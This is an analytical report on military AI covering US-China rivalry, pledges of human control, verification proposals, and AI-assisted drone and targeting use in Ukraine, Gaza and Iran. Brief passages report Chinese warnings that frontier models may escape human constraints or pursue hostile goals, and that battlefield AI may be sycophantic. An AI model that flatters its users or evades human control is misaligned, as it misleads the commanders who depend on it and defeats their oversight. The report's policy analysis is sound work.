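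Some of the work concerns decision-making. In October 2025 Reuters described a planning system that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The researchers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That comparison doesn't measure the quality of the assessments, which may have been poor.

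The PLA has also shown interest in swarms. A 2020 film from the state electronics company CETC showed small drones leaving a truck with 48 launch tubes. In January 2026 state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. A soldier who divided a ten-minute attack equally among 200 drones could give each one only three seconds of attention, so software must be making most of the choices. If the swarm works outside a demonstration, this is step 2, in which decisions move to machines.

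On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside crewed fighters, large underwater drones, armed ground robots, and lasers for shooting down drones. The parade was good evidence that China can build the airframes and hulls. But foreign observers could not tell by looking at the drones whether their software was excellent or unfinished, and they had even less evidence to judge by than the observers who counted Soviet bombers in 1955.

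### How each side reads the other

President Trump watched the parade, called it very impressive and said its hosts had hoped he was watching. Hegseth said the United States did not want conflict but had to rebuild its forces to be ready for one. The parade probably did not change American policy much. Two months earlier, Hegseth had already ordered faster drone purchases, complaining that adversaries were making millions of cheap drones a year. In August 2023, the previous administration had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

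Chinese planners watched American programmes just as closely. Elsa Kania's 2017 report for CNAS, *Battlefield Singularity*, traced much of the PLA's early interest in AI to its study of the Pentagon's plans to regain a technological lead, and to the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion Go player. More recently, Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* described how American policy looks from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In that account, Washington talks of "winning the AI race", tightens its export controls, and restricts Chinese firms, all in the name of national security.

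So each government can point to the other to justify its haste, as the security dilemma predicts. But the evidence for step 1 is weaker for China than for the United States, because no public Chinese order resembles Hegseth's January memorandum. The PLA may have issued one in secret, or it may be testing its systems carefully.

### Doubts inside the Chinese system

Chinese military writers are less confident than the parades suggest. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET's Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by officers and defence researchers. Many of the writers doubted that the PLA had the data, sensors and networks for intelligentised war. They worried that testing was inadequate, that enemies could deceive the software, and that commanders might not trust recommendations nobody could explain. Data is a particular problem because China has not fought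 a major war since 1979. An American paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI weapons. That risk is relevant to the PLA because it has so little recent combat experience that almost any war would be unfamiliar.

Other writers think people will have to hand decisions to machines regardless. Kania quotes a PLA researcher, Chen Hanghui, who expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human minds could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Paul Scharre fears the same race for speed.

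In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" and given it supreme authority, but only in computer war games. In the real PLA, the Communist Party's rule is that it "commands the gun" and that no software may take its place.

That rule may not hold back automation at lower levels. For years, PLA newspapers have published complaints about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The retired American officer Dennis Blasko collected such complaints in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). A general who thinks this badly of his battalion commanders may prefer software that follows his plan exactly. He would then have more power to direct his forces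 but perhaps less ability to predict their behavior in conditions the programmers had not imagined.

Beijing's civilian warnings about AI have become much stronger. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

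The essay's implications for weapons are less clear. It doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy, as jacquesthibs points out. It also concerns frontier models, which pose a different danger from a drone that misidentifies a lorry. But there are other signs of concern in China. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a new Chinese safety framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI, and The Straits Times (2026) found in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. Senior officials in Beijing have at least heard the argument that they might lose control of AI, but this doesn't show whether anyone has told them that a particular weapon is unreliable.

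### Whether a party army is more likely to be wrong

Step 4, in which leaders do not learn of the gap, looks like the most serious weakness of a centralised party army. Promotion depends partly on political loyalty, so a colonel takes a risk by reporting that a favoured drone swarm failed its trials. Leaders are also less likely to hear of the failure from outside the army, because no legislature can demand the results and no newspaper can print them.

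In January 2024 Bloomberg reported an American intelligence assessment of the PLA's Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles. According to the assessment, corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and some silos with lids that did not work properly. Outside specialists questioned the claim about water because many of China's newer missiles use solid fuel. If the assessment was broadly right, the force was less capable than Xi had believed. He then removed a series of senior officers, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. The purges suggest that bad news does eventually reach Xi, but they also give the remaining officers good reason not to report it themselves.

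AI could make this worse. By mid-2026 the *South China Morning Post* had reported a warning to the PLA about AI sycophancy on the battlefield, the tendency of AI to produce answers its users want to hear. A commander whose staff already flatter him would find this tendency especially hard to notice.

However, a party preoccupied with command has a strong motive to keep machines away from big decisions. Like an American president, a Chinese leader may worry that an autonomous weapon will kill the wrong people, but also has to worry about any armed force that doesn't answer to the party. This makes step 2 less likely for decisions such as starting a war. It protects much less against ordinary errors, because a drone under the party's control can still attack a fishing boat by mistake.

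American leaders can be misled too, as the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office suggest, but they can still find out from Congress, an auditor, a court or a supplier such as Anthropic. The PLA is probably more likely than the US military to misjudge how well its systems work, but less likely to hand them the largest decisions. This is a guess based on the two countries' institutions, since no one outside China can compare the PLA's beliefs with its test results.

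### What the two governments have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It covers the decision but not the warning systems and analysis a leader would rely on. A president who ordered a launch because software had falsely detected incoming missiles would still be complying with it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

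Progress after that was slow. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but CNAS (2026) noted that no further discussions had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, in Beijing, the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

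Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents. Both governments announced it on 26 September, along with a coming memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At earlier talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts would presumably cover a cyberattack by an escaped AI agent, but perhaps not a drone that strays over a border because its navigation failed.

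The channel may not have existed by November. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still hoped that in Shenzhen he could set up a channel for reporting risks and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a report based on the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several of his descriptions of it. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Later he said both sides agreed that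 "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises are very different, and none of them defines "major". Under the first, a person would take part in every engagement in which AI made a decision, but that person need only be "involved", which could mean an officer with four seconds to press a button. The last would allow a general to approve an offensive on Monday and leave software to choose each target until Friday.

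Beijing has not publicly confirmed any of them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account, reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they could also refer to civilian AI, such as chatbots.

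In September the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about this, said only that China respected the American choice. If Washington overstated Chinese agreement about the name, it may have done the same about weapons, which is a reason to treat its account with caution. A government could also use the term later to argue that the promise doesn't cover its targeting software, because the software is nowhere near superintelligent.

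Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but a week later Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives Beijing an obvious opportunity to put the understanding in writing.

### The Geneva conference

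While the leaders met in Shenzhen, a much larger group of states was discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the final night. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November the conference dropped the 2028 deadline and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

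Either Russia or the United States can now veto binding rules at the next stage, so the talks are unlikely to restrict a weapon that armies are buying this year. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, though a diplomat might see this outcome as a way to keep both countries in the talks.

China defines the weapons a ban would cover narrowly. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that the weapons of concern share five features, including that no one can stop them once they have started and that they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost any weapon with a working off switch falls outside that definition, so China could support a ban in good faith and still keep every system it paraded in 2025.

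Softer commitments have not done much better. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both China and the United States declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, although the Chinese delegate spoke in favour of "human-centered" military AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI. The United States evidently prefers an understanding with China to a global treaty.

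### Why nobody can see a human decision from outside

Software is harder to inspect than battleships or missiles. Human approval is even harder to inspect, because it takes place inside software and command posts and leaves almost no trace that a foreign government could observe.

An inspector who examined a Chinese attack drone in its hangar might not be able to tell whether a person must approve its attacks. The drone needs a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge either way. The difference may be one software setting, which a technician could switch before the inspection and switch back afterwards. Reading the code would help only if the inspector could be sure that the drones in other hangars ran the same version, and no army would willingly show its targeting code to the country it might have to fight.

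Observers learn little more about human control by watching the drone in flight. If it keeps diving at a ship after jamming has cut its radio link, software must have completed the attack, but an officer may still have approved that ship as a target before the link failed. A busy radio link shows that someone was receiving data, but it is little evidence that the person decided anything.

Even perfect access might not settle the matter. A log could show that an officer approved 200 targets in ten minutes, but she may not have read any of them. This is the problem in step 3, and it affects how a government sees its own forces as well as its rival's. A Chinese general who can't tell whether officers in his own command posts are really supervising or just pressing buttons can't sincerely promise Washington real supervision.

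The two countries haven't agreed on what "human control" means either, so an inspector couldn't check for it. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, who decided to write parallel lists of definitions, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that the Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", but the American list didn't include the phrase.

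### Proposals for checking

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann offered the most detailed scheme in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For every attack, the weapon's control station would record who the operator was, what they saw and when they gave the order. The state would keep the record secret but send an international body its "hash", a short string of characters calculated from the record. No one can work out the record from the hash, and changing even one character of the record would change the hash. If another country later complained about a strike, the state would have to produce a record that matched the hash it had already sent.

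This would stop a government from inventing an approval after the fact. Inspectors could also check strikes at random. If 5% of strikes lacked a proper approval, a sample of 60 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The victims of a strike know when and where it happened, so a state could not easily hide strikes it had failed to record. But the scheme can't show that the operator was paying attention, and governments would have strong reasons to stop sending hashes during a war. It would be more useful for investigating strikes afterwards than for managing a crisis.

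Another approach is to regulate what outsiders can see. Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), suggest limiting a weapon's physical features or observable behaviour rather than its algorithms. States could agree, for example, to keep armed uncrewed boats a certain distance from each other's warships. A breach would show up on radar whether a person or a machine was steering. But such a rule would not settle who decides what the boats do.

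A proposal published in Breaking Defense (2025) would extend the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. CNAS similarly wants specialists to take over the discussion of AI in nuclear operations. In *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Yang (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. He considers a global convention unrealistic for now. A threshold based on something measurable, such as the number of armed drones in one swarm, might be easier to check than a human decision, but nobody has yet proposed one that both armies accept.

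### Whether a promise helps if no one can check it

The pledges of human control have a close precedent in the agreements to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other, which the United States made with Russia in 1994 and with China in 1998. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, and crews could restore the old targets very quickly. Critics called the promise symbolic, but an American missile launched by accident would now come down in the ocean. The promise therefore reduced one danger, and the country that kept it had to give up almost nothing.

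Each country has its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and a simple game shows when those reasons are enough for it to do so. Suppose two states each choose whether to keep humans in charge or automate. If both keep humans in charge, each gets 4. If both automate, each gets 2. If only one automates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will keep humans in charge with probability *p* expects 4*p* from doing the same and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from automating, so keeping humans in charge is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Even without inspectors, a promise from the rival that raised *p* from 60% to 70% would change the state's choice.

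Suppose instead that being the only side to automate is worth 5, because faster machines would win the war. Automating is then better whatever the rival does, and no unverified promise can help. Nuclear launch decisions probably resemble the first case, since a leader gains little by letting a computer start a nuclear war. Swarms and air defences may well resemble the second, and Bessent's looser wording leaves the most room for automating these weapons.

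A promise can also be useful inside the government that makes it. An American or Chinese officer who objects to a fully automatic system can cite her leader's words, which is safer than citing her own doubts. Negotiators who have to explain to foreigners what "involved" means may discover that their own services disagree about it.

Pledges of human control could give false reassurance because they come without inspections. The biological weapons convention had none either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Leaders can also deceive themselves by treating a pledge of human control as evidence that they have it. And if both governments believe that a person authorizes every major attack, they will be more likely to interpret a software failure, such as a drone swarm sinking a destroyer by mistake, as a deliberate act of war.

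The incident channel could correct that impression if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

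## Drones and AI targeting in current wars

A promise of human control is hard to keep if the operator can't communicate with the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between pilots and drones, as well as the satellite signals drones use to navigate. A drone that can navigate or finish an attack by itself is much harder to stop by jamming. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to expect poor connectivity, or none, in most future operations.

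Militaries can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The pilot keeps full control because there is no radio signal to jam. But a cable limits a drone's range, and it can snag or break.

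### One strike from launch to impact

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Suppose a pilot sends one towards a supply truck eight kilometres away. She marks the truck on her screen and tells the software to lock on. When the drone is 500 metres from the truck, a jammer drowns out the radio link and her screen goes blank. A hill could also block the signal as the drone descends.

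In terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone compares each new camera image with the earlier picture of the truck, works out where the truck is now, and steers to keep it in the centre of the view. Without this guidance, the drone would probably miss. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

The pilot chose the truck, so most people would not call this drone an autonomous weapon. But for 18 seconds she can't cancel the attack, even if a family car pulls up beside the truck or the software mistakes a similar truck nearby for the target. She may never find out that either happened. Her commander can at least estimate these risks in advance, because he knows the intended target and how long the drone will fly unsupervised.

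Terminal guidance can also make attacks more accurate. A March 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Fewer drones would then come down elsewhere, possibly on bystanders. However, Steckler notes that these strikes remain imprecise, so a drone may reach a truck and still fail to destroy it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells guidance modules for $300 each.

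### When software picks the target

Suppose the pilot instead gives the drone an area to search and a list of objects to look for. The drone flies there without a link, scans its camera feed, and attacks the first object that looks enough like a military truck. People still chose the area, the list and how close the match must be, but nobody looked at that particular truck. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a Substack post by craigssmith, describes this as removing the last human step.

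The same targeting software can be reliable in one place and dangerous in another. For example, it might correctly recognise 90% of military trucks and mistake 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. If a drone using it searched an area near the front with 50 military trucks and 5 civilian ones, it would pick out an average of 45 military trucks and 0.25 civilian trucks, so fewer than 1% of its possible targets would be civilian. In a town with 5 military trucks and 200 civilian ones, the same error rates would produce an average of 4.5 military trucks and 10 civilian trucks, so more than two-thirds of its possible targets would be civilian.

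A commander who had seen only results from the front could badly misjudge his control over a drone in a town. Laboratory results could mislead him too. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Armies also try to fool each other's software with inflatable decoys, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat.

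### More drones per person and less time to respond

Drones also need pilots, and Ukraine was deploying about 9,000 drones a day in October 2025. Soldiers told Steckler that a new FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. An army short of soldiers has good reason to let one pilot supervise several drones, or to let software fly the difficult last stretch for a beginner.

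*Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race* (Bajak, 2024) reports that one operator supervised more than 100 air and land drones in a 2021 American exercise. In a later one, a commander with only 20 minutes of training managed 45 drones for two and a half hours. If he had divided his time equally, each drone would have received just over three minutes of attention. These results show that the software could keep the drones working together on an army training ground, but they don't show whether the commander would have noticed if a drone had picked the wrong target.

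Combat swarms seem to be less advanced. Steckler found that they still operated under at least one pilot's control and were vulnerable to jamming. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". His doubts are more credible because he sells drone autonomy and would benefit from exaggerating it.

Faster attacks leave defenders less time to decide. Rushton (2026) reports in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* that by October 2026 these drones were outpacing Ukraine's interceptors. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes nearly seven minutes to cover 20 kilometres, while a jet drone flying at 500 takes less than two and a half. If ten jet drones cover that distance together and one officer has to approve every interception, she has about 14 seconds for each. Her army could train more officers,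 detect the drones further away, or let the software fire without her. The last option, which hands the decision to machines as in step 2, is probably the cheapest.

### What Ukraine and Russia were using in 2026

Drones now do most of the killing in Ukraine. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put their share of battlefield strikes at more than 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Steckler concluded in August 2026 that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war were far from autonomous and that all still needed at least one human pilot, so the high share of drone strikes doesn't mean that software chose the targets.

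There have been a few reported exceptions. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) is based on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone entrepreneur. He described a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, with no video link or other way for anyone to supervise them. He said people later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, points out that his statements are the only evidence that such drones have killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the test as unconfirmed.

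On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the specialists found an Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, thinks this may be the first time Russia has used a drone whose onboard AI made all the targeting decisions.

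The wreckage is good evidence of the drone's capabilities but weaker evidence of what it did that day. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. The software might have misidentified something at the petrol station as a military target, or it might have selected a real one and failed to avoid the wall. Only the first would be a target-selection error, and the two faults would need different fixes.

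By December, Russia was using autonomous guidance against Kyiv. On 2 December, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming now stopped Shahed attack drones that relied on satellite navigation or radio control. He said the autonomous ones still got through and were hitting the capital "practically 'at random'" (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). Attacks across Kyiv that day killed at least nine people.

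Beskrestnov gave one possible reason in a *Financial Times* report, which Skuratov (2026) summarises in Ukrainian in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*. Under its standard program, a jammed drone keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel. Under another, it strikes anywhere. The standard program is risky over a city even if the software rarely makes mistakes. If each harmless building has a 1% chance of looking like a target, a drone that examines 100 of them has a 63% chance of mistaking at least one for a target, assuming the errors are independent. Programming the drone to crash in an empty field if it found no target would be safer for people in the city, but it would waste the drone.

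Some observers doubt that the strikes are random. Skuratov reports that the analyst Rob Lee sees the growing number of strikes on central Kyiv as a change in Russian tactics, and that the head of the Ukrainian president's office accused Moscow of openly targeting foreign diplomatic sites. Russian crews can also aim some long-range drones by hand. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes camera-equipped drones that pass signals to each other through a mesh network. When a drone damages an embassy, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a person aimed it there, its software selected the building or its guidance failed.

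If Russian commanders know that their jammed drones will strike almost anything, they have accepted the danger to civilians, or perhaps wanted it, rather than misjudged their control. Ivan Luzghin, an analyst quoted in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), thinks that Russia uses Ukrainian cities as a live testing range for AI-guided drones. He counted roughly 60 to 65 jet drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, and suggests that Russian engineers judge the results partly from videos posted by civilians. His theory is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about Russian motives. If he is right, Russia is replacing trials with attacks on a city, which goes far beyond shortening them (step 1).

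Ukraine has also cut the time it takes to test and approve an uncrewed system, from one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks now. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk of equipment failing at the front, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That policy is reasonable for a cheap drone whose pilot watches it fail, but it works much less well for a drone that selects its own target after losing contact, because the pilot may not know that anything has gone wrong.

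UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. But the same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that human-in-the-loop rules are "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI. His objection supports step 3, in which supervisors catch fewer errors than planners assume, but he did not measure how often operators defer.

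The success rates that officials publish measure different things. According to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet drones in late September. Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi put the rate at 80% on 6 December (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Drapatyi has an obvious interest in reporting progress, though he also called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation". UNITED24 Media gives a success rate "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones, which is the best result rather than the average. None of these figures measures how often autonomous software chose the wrong target.

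### Targeting software in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about how people supervise targeting software come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in *+972 Magazine* about a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had analysed surveillance data on Gaza's population and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

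Lavender did not fire weapons, and officers had to approve its proposals. But one of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly checking that the target was a man, and considered himself little more than a "stamp of approval". That check would catch a woman marked by mistake but would miss a male civilian who had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone.

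The sources also said that before the army approved wide use of Lavender, it checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. The officers described rules that allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a single mistaken name could lead to many deaths.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack was lawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database that brings names to an analyst's attention can influence her even if she formally makes the decision. But they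 conflict on how carefully analysts checked the names, and resolving that would require the system's logs and the records of individual strikes, which the Israeli military has not released.

Abraham's account is strong evidence that a person in the loop may provide little supervision. It is weaker evidence that commanders misjudged their control. If they knew that about one name in ten was wrong and still limited the review to 20 seconds, they knowingly accepted the errors. Commanders would have misjudged their control if the real error rate was much higher than in the sample, and senior ministers would have done so if they believed that every name had received a careful review. Neither has been established publicly.

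Competition with another country's AI programme also explains little here. Hamas had no comparable system, and Israel hurried because of the war and the demand for more targets. Armed forces can evidently reduce human review to almost nothing without an AI arms race.

### The 2026 war with Iran

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. They used the Maven Smart System, which relies mainly on computer vision, software that finds objects in images. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000.

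These figures measure speed, not accuracy, and they come from an agency that helps to run Maven. The military doesn't appear to have published how long its officers spent on each target. If 50 officers each worked 12 hours a day, they could spend six hours on each target at 100 targets a day, 36 minutes at 1,000, and about seven minutes at 5,000. Seven minutes may be plenty for a missile launcher in the desert that a drone is still watching, but it is probably not enough to find out whether a building beside a naval base has become a school.

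One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. In May the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces followed the law of armed conflict "to a T". Steckler wrote in August that the strike was under formal investigation. He did not attribute it to Maven or Claude, and it would be a mistake to assume that AI caused it. Long before Maven existed, in 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA got its location wrong.

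Targeting software can still increase the number of such mistakes by enabling more attacks, even if the error rate stays the same. If half a percent of targets are wrong, a force that attacks 1,000 targets makes about five mistakes, and one that attacks 13,000 makes about 65. The software could also lower the error rate, for example by detecting a playground in a recent photograph that an exhausted analyst had missed. To find out which effect was larger, investigators would need to compare errors per strike in Iran with those in an earlier campaign and allow for differences in the targets.

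The speed of the campaign is better evidence for step 2 than for misjudged control. People kept the authority to approve strikes, but software played a much larger part in deciding which strikes they considered. Steckler also notes that commanders had struggled to get favourable strategic results from the bombing, so they may have gained more control over how fast they could strike than over the outcome of the war.

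### Why American adoption has been slow

Steckler finds eight obstacles to military AI in the United States: technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industrial capacity, testing, fitting new systems into existing units, and human oversight. His study is some of the best evidence against the idea that rivalry quickly pushes armed forces into automation. Officials can order an "AI-first" military in a few months, but carrying out changes can take much longer. The Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

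Replicator is his clearest example of an ambitious programme that fell short. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most of them were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed slow contracting rules and a selection committee whose members may have lacked the necessary technical expertise.

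Replicator's failure also partly supports step 1. Steckler writes that the Switchblade had underperformed in Ukraine because limited early testing left it unprepared for sophisticated jamming. Officials bought the drone for Replicator despite this known weakness, and the programme was still too slow to deliver the promised numbers. A hurried programme can therefore field poorly tested weapons even when it misses its deadline.

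The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, which covers Replicator up to late 2024, judged that fully autonomous weapons suitable for defending Taiwan were at least five years away. It expected American leaders to avoid using them during a Chinese blockade, because the weapons' decisions would be hard to understand and could escalate the crisis. But it warned that better jamming would make such weapons more urgently needed and that Replicator could encourage China to build more of its own.

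Some commanders have also held back equipment they didn't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of a warship delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat. Army units deployed without their Shadow reconnaissance drones after finding other aircraft more reliable. Both decisions count against step 1, because the people closest to the danger demanded more proof than the people buying the equipment did.

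The Shadow also provides unusually direct evidence for step 4, in which leaders do not learn of a problem. For about a decade, the Army tried to pair these drones with Apache helicopters, although crews soon found that this worked poorly. Steckler, who served in one of the units involved, writes that the Army rewarded officers for persisting and reporting success, and gave junior leaders few ways to raise concerns. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the project, and was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would retire the Shadow. The drone was not an AI weapon and its faults mostly wasted money, but an autonomous weapon's faults could go unreported in the same way.

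Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of the obstacles, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. The caution he describes may therefore weaken as rivalry intensifies. He argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, partly because soldiers who distrust a system won't use it.

### Failures in American drone trials

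Recent trials give soldiers good reason to distrust drones. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a US Navy test off California in which one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents to software faults and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and another supplier's software.

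In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril had stopped responding to commands during a Navy exercise that May. The boats shut down as a safety measure and drifted, endangering other vessels, and sailors warned in a report that someone could be killed. The *Journal* also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones because they crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

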